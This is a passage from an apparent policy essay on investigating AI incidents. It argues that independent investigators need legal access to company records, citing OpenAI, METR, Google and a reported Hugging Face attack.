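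Access to evidence is the harder problem. Outsiders pieced together the wiki incident from the site's edit history without OpenAI's permission. But investigators who need a company's internal records, as METR did, depend on its consent, and a company that fears the result can refuse. Companies that agree have usually controlled what the investigators could publish. Disclosure can also draw scrutiny. After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked it to preserve its documents, while Google avoided public questions about its own incidents for weeks by staying silent.

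For the most serious incidents, governments should give an independent investigator a legal right to the records and the final say over its own conclusions. Only information that would be dangerous to release should be redacted. The railroad research suggests that the investigator would still need a regulator's backing. The new AI laws require companies to report some incidents, but not to show that they have fixed a weakness a competitor has already found.
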